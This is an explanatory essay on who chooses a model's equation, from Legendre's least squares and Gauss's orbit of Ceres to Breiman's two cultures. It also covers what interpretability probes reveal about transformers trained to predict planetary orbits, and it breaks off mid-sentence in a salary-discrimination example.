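# Human-authored and machine-learned models: who chooses the equation, and what can be read from it afterwards

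## What people choose and what algorithms choose when a model is built

A predictive model is a rule that turns known quantities into an estimate of an unknown one. It might use a date to estimate the position of a planet, a patient's test results to estimate the risk of death, or a chess position to estimate the chance of winning. Statisticians call the rule's shape its functional form, meaning the equation that links inputs to output before anyone has filled in the numbers. A number that comes from fitting the equation to data is a parameter. In a human-authored model, people write down the functional form, even if calculation then supplies the parameters. In a machine-learned model, people choose a flexible family of functions that can take many shapes, and an automatic procedure called training determines the model's final shape.

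Algorithms have supplied the parameters of models since 1805, when the French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre published a general procedure for doing so in *On the Method of Least Squares*. An algorithm computes the coefficients of an ordinary regression equation, just as one computes the weights of a neural network. In newer models, training also determines much of the form and many of the features (the input quantities as the model receives them).

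### The choices in any model

Suppose someone records that a body falling from rest covers 4.9 metres in one second, 19.6 in two and 44.1 in three. To predict how far it falls in four seconds, that person has to make six decisions.

| Choice | For the falling body | In a fitted equation | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Time and distance, but not weight or air pressure | People | People |
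| Features | Time, or time squared | People | People supply the inputs; training forms further features inside the network |
| Functional form | Distance grows with the square of time | People | People choose the family; training determines the form within it |
| Parameters | The strength of gravity | Calculation | Calculation |
| Measure of error | The square of each miss | People | People |
| Data | Three readings, from one to three seconds | People | People |

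A feature may be a direct measurement, like time, or the result of a rule that people wrote, like the square of time. A model seldom matches every observation, so the fitting procedure needs a measure of error to compare one set of misses with another. If the measure squares each miss, one miss of two metres counts as much as four misses of one metre.

Legendre began with equations whose form the astronomer already had. They contained a few unknowns, and there were more observations than unknowns, so no values could satisfy every equation at once. He wrote that "a degree of arbitrariness necessarily enters" in deciding how to spread the errors. He proposed making the sum of their squares as small as possible, partly because this was easy to apply. The method is to multiply each equation by the coefficient of the unknown in it, add up the results, and solve. For the falling body the equation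 is d = ½gt², where d is distance, t is time and g is the unknown. The coefficients of g at one, two and three seconds are 0.5, 2 and 4.5. Multiplying each distance by its coefficient and adding gives 240.1, and the squares of the coefficients add up to 24.5, so g is 240.1 divided by 24.5, or 9.8.

Anyone who can multiply can do this without knowing any physics. The choice of data, though, stayed with the astronomer even after the calculation: Legendre advised discarding equations whose errors looked too large to be admissible and then solving again with the rest. (He may not have been first. Stigler (1981), in *Gauss and the Invention of Least Squares*, argued, without claiming proof, that Carl Friedrich Gauss, who fitted orbits to observations, probably had the method well before him.)

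### Fisher's three problems

More than a century later, Fisher (1922) was the first to set out this division of labour as a theory, in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*. He described the purpose of statistics as reducing data, which means replacing more figures than the mind can take in with a few quantities that keep the relevant information. The statistician does this by imagining an infinite population from which the data are a random sample, and describing that population with a mathematical law. The bell-shaped normal distribution, for instance, needs only two parameters, the mean and the standard deviation.

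Fisher, then chief statistician at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England, sorted the work into three kinds of problem. Specification is choosing the mathematical form of the population. Estimation is choosing a method for calculating its parameters from a sample. Distribution is working out how the calculated values vary from one sample to the next. Hand (2015) writes in *From evidence to understanding* that statisticians had hardly used the word "parameter" before this paper, and that they often used the same name for a true value and its estimate.

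Questions about estimation turned out to have provable answers. Fisher compared two ways of estimating the standard deviation of a normal population, one from the average size of the deviations and one from the average of their squares. Both give the right value when applied to the whole population, but the second is more precise, and the first needs about 14 per cent more observations to match it.

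Fisher offered nothing comparable for specification, which he called "entirely a matter for the practical statistician". Experience suggests which forms are likely to suit, and the statistician can test the choice afterwards. Fisher valued Karl Pearson's test of goodness of fit because it gave an objective check on a form chosen by judgement. He acknowledged that statisticians also had to keep to forms they knew how to handle, or for which someone had already computed the tables, but added that such considerations might change greatly within a generation.

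Lehmann (1990), in *Model Specification*, found that statisticians since Fisher had concentrated on deriving good procedures for an assumed model and, until fairly recently, had paid little attention to how to choose one. Spanos (2006), in *Where do statistical models come from*, made the same complaint. Both wrote to fill this gap, so they had some reason to stress it, but it is also visible in Fisher's own scheme. Machine learning in effect moves much of model specification into the calculation, and the statistician Leo Breiman divided his profession into two cultures according to whether they accepted this.

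### Three models of a falling body

The three readings are enough to show what depends on the form of the equation. Here are three models a person might fit to them, each with its prediction for four seconds.

| Model | What fitting produces | Misses on the three readings | Prediction at 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = ½gt² | g = 9.8 | None | 78.4 m |
| Straight line in t | Slope 19.6, intercept about −16.3 | About 1.6, 3.3 and 1.6 m | About 62.1 m |
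| Nearest neighbour | A stored copy of the readings | None | 44.1 m |

The nearest-neighbour rule finds the recorded time closest to the one given and returns the distance recorded for it. At four seconds, or at forty, it returns 44.1 metres. If the body keeps falling freely, the correct distance at four seconds is 78.4 metres, so the rule is wrong by more than 34 metres. The rule and the formula both match the recorded readings exactly, so they can't be distinguished by how well they fit the data. They differ in form, and the person who wrote ½gt² brought that form from outside the data.

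The fitted numbers also differ in kind, because only the formula's number corresponds to a physical quantity that doesn't depend on the particular readings. The 9.8 is the acceleration due to gravity near the Earth's surface, in metres per second squared. A physicist can get the same value with a pendulum, and fitting the formula to readings at two, three and four seconds gives 9.8 again. Fitting the line to those later readings raises its slope from 19.6 to 29.4, because the slope is only the body's average speed between the first reading and the last. The original line's intercept would place the body 16.3 metres above its starting point at the moment of release.

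A small change to the features fixes the linear fit. If someone squares the times first and gives those squares to the same line-fitting program, it returns a slope of 4.9 and an intercept of zero, and it predicts 78.4 metres. The algorithm is unchanged; the person supplied the physics by squaring the times. An equation whose form a person chose can still fail. In air, a falling body eventually stops accelerating and the formula then overstates the distance, which can't be seen from three short readings.

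A learning method's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to settle on when the data leave several possible. The nearest-neighbour rule, for example, is biased towards flat answers beyond the edge of its data. Every method has an inductive bias. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, cites David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The theorem rules out a method that suits every problem, but it is little help in predicting which method will do well in practice, because the average gives as much weight to problems with no pattern as to lawful ones like falling bodies. Bau also retells a story about Gerald Sussman, who, as a novice programmer, wired a neural network at random so that it would have no preconceptions about tic-tac-toe. His teacher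 Marvin Minsky shut his eyes and said he was doing so to make the room empty. The network still had preconceptions, but Sussman didn't know what they were.

### The main kinds of model

Logistic regression is the standard human-authored form for yes-or-no outcomes. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and passes the total s through the curve 1/(1 + e^−s), which turns any number into a probability. People choose the features and the form, and a fitting algorithm sets the weights. Each weight has a fixed meaning, because raising its feature by one unit multiplies the odds of a "yes" by the same factor, whatever values the other features take.

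A decision tree is a series of questions, usually about one feature at a time, such as whether a patient's blood pressure exceeds 150. People can write one by hand, and emergency crews sort casualties with a tree short enough to memorise. An algorithm can also build one from data. The best-known method, which Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, finds the feature and threshold that split the cases into the purest groups, then repeats the process within each group. It measures impurity as 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each class, so a group that is half "yes" and half "no" scores 0.5 and a uniform group scores 0. Because the method takes the best split at each step, it can miss a smaller tree that predicts better overall. The learned tree has the same form as a hand-written one, so it can be just as easy to read.

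A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed curve or threshold to the result. The next layer takes these outputs as its inputs. Training usually starts from random weights. The program compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. *Deep Learning*, by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, calls the method for calculating those changes backpropagation and describes how training produces several levels of representation, each computed from the one before. In a network for images, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects, though no engineer wrote a rule for either.

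A transformer is a neural network for sequences, such as the words of a sentence or the moves of a game. It processes each sequence by calculating how relevant that sequence's elements are to one another and weighting them accordingly. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset, so the network's weights start from their earlier values instead of random ones.

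Researchers often test what information a trained network holds with a linear probe, a simple linear model trained to predict a specified quantity from the network's internal activations (the numbers its units produce on a given input). If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in a form that is easy to extract. Finding out whether the network uses this information to produce its output takes a different experiment.

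The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a common measure for comparing models that rank cases by risk. It is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives risks of 0.8 and 0.3 to two patients who died, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three who survived. The model puts five of the six possible pairs in the right order, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC depends only on the order, so a model can have a high AUC even if every probability it gives is too high.

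### Three senses of interpretability

In a passage that Bau quotes, Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Interpretability, broadly, is the degree to which a person can work out from a model's contents how it produces its outputs. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) showed that researchers were using the word in several senses, and that claims about which models are interpretable depend on the sense used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined and sorts models by Lipton's categories.

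A model is transparent in one sense if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability. It depends more on the model's size than on its type. A person couldn't work through a regression with thousands of terms or a very deep tree this way, and Lipton points out that a compact neural network could be more transparent than either.

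Lipton also describes decomposability, which requires that a model's inputs, parameters and intermediate steps each make sense to a person. Logistic regression seems decomposable, but the meaning of a weight depends on what else is in the model. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. He adds that linear models often need heavily processed features to match the accuracy of neural networks, and such features may mean little to anyone.

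*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) turned both senses into survey questions. Respondents picked a formula's output from several options and answered questions about how the formula behaves as one variable moves across an interval. A review of the field, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), holds that any model a person can follow as a whole must also have parts that make sense. That seems too strict, because a person can compute a two-term equation with inputs labelled only x₁ and x₂ by hand in seconds without knowing what either term stands for. The nearest-neighbour rule for the falling body is just as easy to follow, but no part of it corresponds to gravity.

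The remaining sense, post hoc explanation, requires less of the model itself. A separate method explains the model's output after the model has been built. For an image classifier, the explanation may be a saliency map, which marks the pixels that would most affect the output if they changed. Other explanations include a list of similar past cases, or a simple linear model that imitates the complicated one near a single input. Post hoc explanations are attractive because people can keep the more accurate model and still get some account of what it does.

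Lipton worries that an explanation of a model's behavior may be plausible but wrong. Moving an image by one pixel can produce a very different saliency map. He also describes how researchers trained one model to play a game and another to explain the first model's strategy in words, using explanations from human players. The second model learned to imitate the players' explanations, but nothing in its training ensured that it described what the first model was doing.

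Even a faithful explanation describes only the model, not the world. For example, the nearest-neighbour rule returns 44.1 metres at both 3.9 and 4.1 seconds, so a local linear model fitted to the rule around four seconds gives time a weight of zero. This describes the rule correctly, but anyone who took it as a description of a falling body would conclude that the body had stopped.

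## Planetary orbits: from Gauss's ellipse to a trained transformer

### Six numbers for Ceres

On 1 January 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi, an astronomer in Palermo, recorded a faint point of light that moved against the stars over the following nights. He called it Ceres, and it is now classed as a dwarf planet. Piazzi followed it until 11 February, when illness, bad weather and the approaching Sun stopped him. In those 41 days Ceres had crossed only three degrees of sky, and by the time it was far enough from the Sun to see again, nobody knew where to look. MacTutor's *The Missing Planet*, an article in an online archive on the history of mathematics, describes how other astronomers calculated orbits and searched without success, until some began to joke that Ceres did not exist. On 7 December Franz Xaver von Zach found it very close to where Carl Friedrich Gauss, then 24, had predicted.

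Gauss already knew what kind of curve to look for, because Newton had shown that any body moving under the Sun's attraction follows a conic section (an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola) with the Sun at one focus. For an ellipse, six numbers called the orbital elements fix the orbit and the planet's place on it. ThatsMaths' *Gauss Predicts the Orbit of Ceres* explains what each one describes. The table gives Gauss's values of December 1801 beside a modern calculation from Piazzi's observations. Distances are in astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's mean distance from the Sun).

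| Element | What it describes | Gauss, 1801 | Modern least-squares fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-major axis | Size of the ellipse | 2.764 | 2.785 |
| Eccentricity | Shape (0 for a circle) | 0.082 | 0.069 |
| Inclination | Tilt against the plane of the Earth's orbit | 10°36′ | 10°36′ |
| Ascending node | Direction in which the planet crosses that plane going north | 81°2′ | 80°55′ |
| Aphelion | Direction of the point farthest from the Sun | 326°54′ | 318°12′ |
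| Mean longitude | Place along the orbit at the end of 1800 | 77°54′ | 75°48′ |

In the preface to his 1809 book, translated in MacTutor's *Theory of the Motion of the Heavenly Bodies Moving about the Sun*, Gauss described his problem as finding an orbit "without any hypothetical assumption". He meant without assuming in advance that the orbit was a circle, as astronomers had first done for Uranus, or a parabola, as they usually did for comets. He still took the conic section from Newton, and he needed it because Piazzi had seen Ceres for less than 3 per cent of its orbit, which takes about 4.6 years, and many curves fit so short an arc.

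A planet's future position in the sky can be calculated fairly directly from its six orbital elements. The semi-major axis gives the period, by Kepler's third law. Kepler's second law, that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, then gives the planet's place on the ellipse at any date. This step uses Kepler's equation, M = E − e sin E, where M is an angle that grows steadily with time, e is the eccentricity and E is an angle that marks the planet's position. The remaining elements set the ellipse's orientation in space, and combining the result with the Earth's position gives the direction in which to point a telescope.

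Gauss had to work back from observations to the orbit. Each telescope observation gave two angles but no distance, so he needed at least three observations to find the six unknowns. According to *200 years of least squares method* (Abdulle and Wanner, 2002), he started with those of 2 January, 22 January and 11 February because it helped to have the middle one exactly halfway between the others. He then repeated the calculation with other dates and checked each result against the remaining data.

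Popular accounts often say that he found Ceres by the method of least squares, but there is good reason to doubt this. ThatsMaths repeats the claim and admits in a footnote that it is uncertain. Abdulle and Wanner, who are numerical analysts rather than historians, conclude from the surviving calculations that Gauss did not use least squares for the orbit that led to the rediscovery. They think he began to use it afterwards, when more observations came in, though their evidence for that is only one sentence in a summary he wrote and the accuracy of his later results. Gauss's book doesn't settle the matter either, because he wrote in the preface that "scarcely any trace of resemblance" remained between his first method and the published one. (This is compatible with Stigler's view that Gauss already had least squares by then. He may have had it and not used it here.)

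Abdulle and Wanner also fitted an orbit to all nineteen of Piazzi's observations by least squares, as Gauss does in the popular story. Their orbit, in the last column of the table, matches the observations better than Gauss's does, but Gauss's is closer to the true one. Some of Piazzi's measurements contain slight errors, and because the arc is so short, a slight error in the data greatly changes the elements. The parameters that fit best may therefore not be the most accurate, even when the form of the equation is right. But each parameter describes a property of the orbit, so astronomers could later compare them one by one with the real orbit and see that the direction of the ellipse, for example, was off by several degrees.

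### Programs that search for formulas

Kepler had no theory of gravity from which to derive the form of his laws. He arrived at his third law, published in 1619, by comparing numbers until he found a pattern. In symbolic regression, a computer does this kind of work by searching for a short formula that fits the data.

Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues developed BACON, an early program of this kind, at Carnegie Mellon University from the late 1970s. It relied on a few simple rules. If two quantities rose together, the program calculated their ratio. If one rose while the other fell, it calculated their product. If a quantity stayed the same in every case, the program reported it as a law. The table shows these rules applied to three planets, where a is the semi-major axis in astronomical units and T is the period in years.

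| Planet | a | T | a/T | a²/T | a³/T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance (a) and period (T) rise together, so the program tries a/T. This ratio falls as a rises, so the program multiplies the two to get a²/T. That rises as a/T falls, so it multiplies those to get a³/T², which is the same for all three planets. This is Kepler's third law, and the program found it without any information about gravity. But people had already chosen distance and period as the quantities to compare, and had left out the planets' colours, sizes and numbers of moons.

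The law is useful for planets nobody has seen. Years before Piazzi's discovery, von Zach left sealed envelopes with other astronomers predicting a planet between Mars and Jupiter at a distance of 2.82 astronomical units with a period of 4.74 years. He needed to guess only one of these numbers because the law gives the other, and 2.82³ divided by 4.74² is almost exactly 1.

Most later programs search by a kind of artificial evolution. The user supplies a list of operations, such as addition, multiplication and sine. The program assembles random formulas from them, keeps the ones that fit best, alters and recombines these, and repeats this many times. A penalty for length stops it from choosing a long formula that happens to pass through every data point. Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, justify preferring short formulas by the principle that the simplest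 formula that fits is most likely the right one. Their example is cos x and the polynomial 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24, which are hard to tell apart when x is small. At x = 1 the cosine is 0.540 and the polynomial is 0.542, but at x = 6 the cosine is 0.96 and the polynomial is 37.

Their own method was a neural network whose units could compute sines, cosines and products, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero, leaving a short formula. They trained it on 1,000 slightly noisy samples of a pendulum's motion and compared it with an ordinary neural network. Both predicted well within the range of the training data. Outside that range, the ordinary network's predictions soon deteriorated. Their network continued to predict well because it had found the correct formula, which contains a sine, one of the functions they had built into it.

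Searches like these become very slow as formulas get longer and variables more numerous, so running one on the motions of a whole solar system is impractical. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, avoided this problem by first training a graph network, a neural network that treats each body as a point and computes a "message" for every pair of bodies. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) had already described this arrangement's close resemblance to classical mechanics, since the messages can stand for the forces between bodies, and adding up the messages for each body gives the total force on it.

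Lemos and colleagues also built Newton's laws of motion into the network, so that a body's acceleration had to equal the total force on it divided by its mass. They trained it on 30 years of trajectories of the Sun, the planets and their large moons. The network learned the mass of each body and a function for the force between any two. The researchers then ran symbolic regression on the force function alone, and it returned a formula equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation.

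Gauss knew the full form of his model and had to find only six numbers. Lemos and colleagues supplied the laws of motion and the idea that bodies attract one another in pairs, and their method found the masses and the formula for the attraction. They present this as evidence that the method could discover laws nobody knows yet. It may well do so where scientists already know how forces produce motion, but this test gives little idea of what would happen where they don't.

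### Short equations and understood ones

Symbolic regression produces a formula that people can read, but Rowan and Doostan (2025) argue in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* that researchers in this field confuse a short equation with an understood one. They compared sixteen papers on discovering equations from data. All sixteen linked interpretability with short formulas, and only two also linked it with the physical mechanism behind the formulas.

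Many of these papers hold up Kepler's laws as the model to follow, but Rowan and Doostan point out that Kepler had no idea why his laws were true. Newton's explanation came almost seventy years after the third law. For a circular orbit it takes only a few lines. The Sun, of mass M, attracts a planet of mass m at distance a with a force GMm/a², where G is a constant of nature. Keeping the planet on its circle requires a force of 4π²ma/T². Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

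a³/T² = GM/4π².

The value depends on the Sun's mass but not on the planet's, so Earth, Mars and Jupiter share the same value, and bodies that orbit something else should have a different one. For Jupiter's moons it is about 0.00096 in the same units, because Jupiter has roughly a thousandth of the Sun's mass. Someone with only the table of planets could have checked whether moons obey the same kind of law, but would have had no reason to connect the new value with Jupiter's mass.

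The search for Ceres involved another short formula, now known as the Titius–Bode law. It gives the distances of the planets as 0.4, then 0.4 + 0.3, then 0.4 + 0.6, doubling the second term each time. It roughly matched the six planets known when Johann Titius proposed it. It also predicted the distances of two undiscovered bodies, giving 19.6 for Uranus, whose real distance is 19.2, and 2.8 for the gap in which Piazzi found Ceres, at 2.77. By the usual standards this was a great success, but no one could derive the formula from anything, and it gives 38.8 for Neptune, which astronomers discovered in 1846 at a distance of about 30.

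Rowan and Doostan therefore propose that a learned model in physics is interpretable only if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it fills in a part that such a derivation leaves to measurement. This requirement is much stricter than the ones Lipton described. Kepler's third law is already transparent, because a person can see exactly how it turns a distance into a period, but Kepler had no explanation for the planets' motion. Under this definition, no one could interpret a newly discovered basic law, because there would be nothing deeper to derive it from. Rowan and Doostan accept this consequence. They still see a use for short formulas, because a scientist may one day derive one from known principles, as Newton did with Kepler's, but has little hope of deriving the millions of weights in a neural network.

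### A transformer trained to predict positions

Lemos and colleagues had built the concept of force into their network. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network would learn that concept just by learning to predict where planets go next. A foundation model is a network that developers train on a large body of data and then adapt to many tasks. Many people hope that this training teaches it something about how the world works.

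The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with between one and ten planets. They varied the masses of the stars and planets and chose orbital shapes resembling those of known planets around other stars. They computed the positions by solving Kepler's equation, as Gauss had done, and ignored the weak attraction between planets. They wrote each system as a sequence of positions at intervals of a week or six months. To turn the positions into tokens, the units a language model processes, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 astronomical units wide. The training set contained 20 billion tokens.

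They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on these sequences to predict the next token. On systems it had not seen before, its R² was above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. When predicting one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

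A network could predict this well by using Newton's laws, by fitting ellipses, or by some other method nobody has thought of. To find out which, the researchers developed what they call an inductive bias probe. In Newtonian mechanics, everything that happens next depends on the state of the system, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers reasoned that a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should rely on the state when it learns something new from a few examples.

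In the test, the researchers invent a quantity that depends only on the state, in this case a randomly weighted sum of its components. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples to predict it, then record the copy's predictions for new orbits. They do this for 100 different quantities, using a new copy each time. If the network relies on the state, every copy should give nearly the same prediction for two orbits in nearly the same state, and usually different predictions for orbits in very different states. For comparison, they do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that takes the true state as its input.

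The transformer did badly, often giving similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states. This result is evidence about what information the network uses, which a linear probe can't show.

The researchers then tested the transformer on force, a quantity that physicists use. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the correct answer for 1 per cent of the observations, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. To make this easier, they included two correct answers from each test system. The masses within a system don't change, so the network only had to work out how the force varies with distance. They then drew five random samples of its predictions and used symbolic regression to look for a formula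 relating the force to the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r. Newton's law would be m₁m₂/r² multiplied by a constant.

| Sample | Formula found for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law. Three of the five don't include the distance, so they imply that a planet would feel the same force everywhere on its orbit.

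The oracle is important because a failure in the formula search could have produced the same result. It is a nearest-neighbour rule that draws on the two closest cases, and Vafa and colleagues gave it the true state as input. When they ran the same search on its predictions, they recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The oracle contained no more physics than the nearest-neighbour rule for the falling body, and it succeeded because people had given it the right features.

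Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample, which is a stronger reading than the evidence requires. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same pool of test data, and a search over formulas always returns something, even if no short formula fits. The sines and cosines in the table were among the operations the researchers had allowed. It is probably safer to conclude that the network's force predictions did not follow any stable formula in the masses and the distance. That is still a serious failure for a network that predicted positions almost perfectly.

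The researchers got a similar result when they trained another transformer on a simpler problem, systems of just two bodies with similar masses. The force formula they obtained was m₁/e^r, which is also wrong. In a small additional test, they gave three language models from 2025 a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without telling them what the values were, and most of the models' guesses for the remaining values were poor. This test is much weaker evidence because it covered only five solar systems and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

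Another experiment, with the board game Othello, suggests how a network can predict so well without learning the underlying state. The researchers trained networks on the moves of many games, and more than 99 per cent of the networks' top-ranked moves were legal. They then fine-tuned one network to reconstruct the board from the moves. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one. A network that only has to predict the next move can ignore differences between boards that don't affect that move. Something similar may have happened with the orbits, because the training never required the network to separate out the masses or calculate a force. Vafa and colleagues describe the result as a set of heuristics that work for one task and fail on others, much like those found in networks that do arithmetic.

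Training on sequences still helped with new tasks. When fine-tuned to judge which player had more pieces, a transformer first trained on Othello games was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from random weights.

### Kepler or Newton, depending on the context length

Lemos and colleagues had built Newton's laws of motion into their model, which Vafa and colleagues see as the main difference between the two results. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried an approach in between, testing whether a transformer could learn about forces if they changed three general design choices without building in any physics.

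The first was the division of space into bins. Each bin is represented by a list of numbers that is random at the start of training, so two neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than two at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the transformer released by Vafa and colleagues had learned this only roughly. A linear probe could recover a bin's true coordinate with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit plotted from the recovered positions broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map can't calculate distances reliably, and so can't calculate gravity either.

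In smaller experiments with waves, they measured how the quality of this map depends on the number of bins V and the amount of training data D. The shortfall, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, so doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Using fewer bins improves the map but makes every position less precise. The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

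Vafa and colleagues had also tried ordinary numbers and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues think this is because a network predicting a long stretch of an orbit has to use its own earlier predictions as inputs, so small errors build up. In their experiments, the predicted planet often fell into the Sun or flew off into space. Their second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers predicted orbits better than networks that used bins, at every training set size tested.

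A network trained this way still did not represent forces accurately. For that, the researchers had to make a third change, to the context length, which is the number of past positions the network can use for each prediction. Their reasoning came from the form of Newton's laws. If Δt is a short interval of time, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + A(Δt)²,

where r(t) is the position now, r(t − Δt) is the one before it, and A is the acceleration. The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. Gravity accounts for the last term. A network that receives only the two latest positions therefore has to work out the acceleration, because it has no longer history from which it could get the answer in another way.

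Liu and colleagues used linear probes to test what each network's activations contained. With a context of 2 positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, but the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of only about 0.9. With a context of 100, they recovered the ellipse's dimensions and orientation with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with only about 0.9. As the context grew from 2 to 100, the force gradually became harder to recover and the ellipse easier. The researchers call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian.

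The quantities in the Keplerian network are close to the ones Gauss calculated. They include the semi-major axis and a vector that points to where the planet comes nearest the Sun and whose length depends on the eccentricity. Three of the six elements of Ceres's orbit describe the same things. Two of the others give the tilt of the orbit's plane, which isn't needed when all the orbits lie in the same plane. The designers gave the network no information about ellipses, but its input covered enough of each orbit to calculate one.

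The Keplerian network also made better long-range predictions. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. They still prefer the Newtonian network because they expect a model of the mechanism to keep working in situations unlike its training data. This is plausible, since Newton's law could do things that Kepler's couldn't, but they offer it as speculation and did not test it.

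There is some reason to doubt that it would hold for this network. Every training orbit had a single planet, and the star's mass was always the same, so the data could not show how the force depends on mass. The network would presumably give the wrong force for a heavier star, because two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly the star attracts it. Vafa and colleagues simulated stars that varied tenfold in mass. To predict their planets' motion, a network would need at least three positions or some other way to learn the mass, so the method that produced a Newtonian network here would not work unchanged on the original problem.

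The difference between the two networks is also easy to overstate. If the star's mass is known, a planet's orbital elements can be calculated from its position and velocity, and vice versa, so a Newtonian and a Keplerian description can contain exactly the same information. They differ in which quantities are easy to read and which new questions are easy to answer. The inductive bias probe compared the transformer that failed it with an oracle that used masses, positions and velocities. A network that had organised the same information around ellipses might also have done badly, although the poor map of space that Liu and colleagues found makes it doubtful that this transformer was so well organised.

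In all of these experiments, people's choices strongly influenced which law came out. Lemos and colleagues obtained the law of gravitation after building in the laws of motion, and Liu and colleagues obtained either forces or ellipses by changing a single number. That number is a much weaker hint than a law of physics, and a designer could reasonably try several values without knowing what any of them would produce. But Liu and colleagues chose 2 because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. If they had picked the network that predicted best, they would have obtained ellipses.

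People also needed to know what to look for afterwards. A linear probe can only test for a quantity that someone has named, and the inductive bias probe needs a full description of the state. Both groups acknowledge this limitation. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a formula search that would examine a network's activations without a target, but they have not built one. They also did not run the inductive bias probe on their own networks, so it is unclear whether the Newtonian network would use the force it computes when learning a new task.

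## The dispute among statisticians over assumed equations

Gauss could take the form of his equation from Newton's laws, but a statistician who studies university salaries or liver disease has no such law to start from. Fisher had left the choice of form to experience, and most statisticians began by assuming a standard equation, such as a linear or logistic regression. Breiman (2001) argued in *Statistical Modeling* that this habit had produced questionable science and kept statisticians from working on many of the most interesting problems.

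### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman pictured nature as a black box that takes in input variables and produces a response. Someone with records of both may want to predict future responses, or to learn how nature connects the response to the inputs.

Statisticians in what Breiman called the data modelling culture assume that the box contains a particular equation plus random noise. They fit the parameters, test whether the fit is acceptable, and interpret the coefficients as information about nature. Those in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the contents of the box as unknown and look for any function that predicts well from the inputs. They judge a model by its accuracy on cases they kept out of the fitting. Breiman estimated that 98 per cent of statisticians were data modellers.

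He had formed his views during thirteen years as a consultant. In one project he tried to predict the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables. He fitted large linear regressions to five years of data, added squares and products of the variables, and tested the result on two further years. The model gave too many false alarms. In another, he had to use a compound's mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments, to tell whether it contained chlorine. The standard equations were hard to apply because the spectra varied in length. He turned what chemists knew about chlorine into 1,500 yes-or-no questions, and an algorithm built a decision tree by choosing which questions to use and in what order. The tree was right about 95 per cent of the time.

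### What a coefficient describes

Breiman wrote that when someone fits an equation and draws conclusions from it, "the conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". If the equation is a poor imitation of nature, the conclusions may be wrong. His example is a study of sex discrimination in university salaries, in which a statistician fitted a linear equation that predicted salary from gender and measures of academic performance. The gender coefficient was significant at the 5 per cent level, which means that if the equation were right and the true coefficient were zero, chance would produce one that large less than one time in twenty. People accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, although nobody had checked whether a linear equation could have produced the salaries.

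An invented department shows how this can go wrong. It pays everyone 60,000 after ten years of service, 80,000 after twenty and 80,000 after thirty. All the men have served twenty years, and the women have served either ten or thirty. A statistician who assumes a linear equation gets, in thousands,

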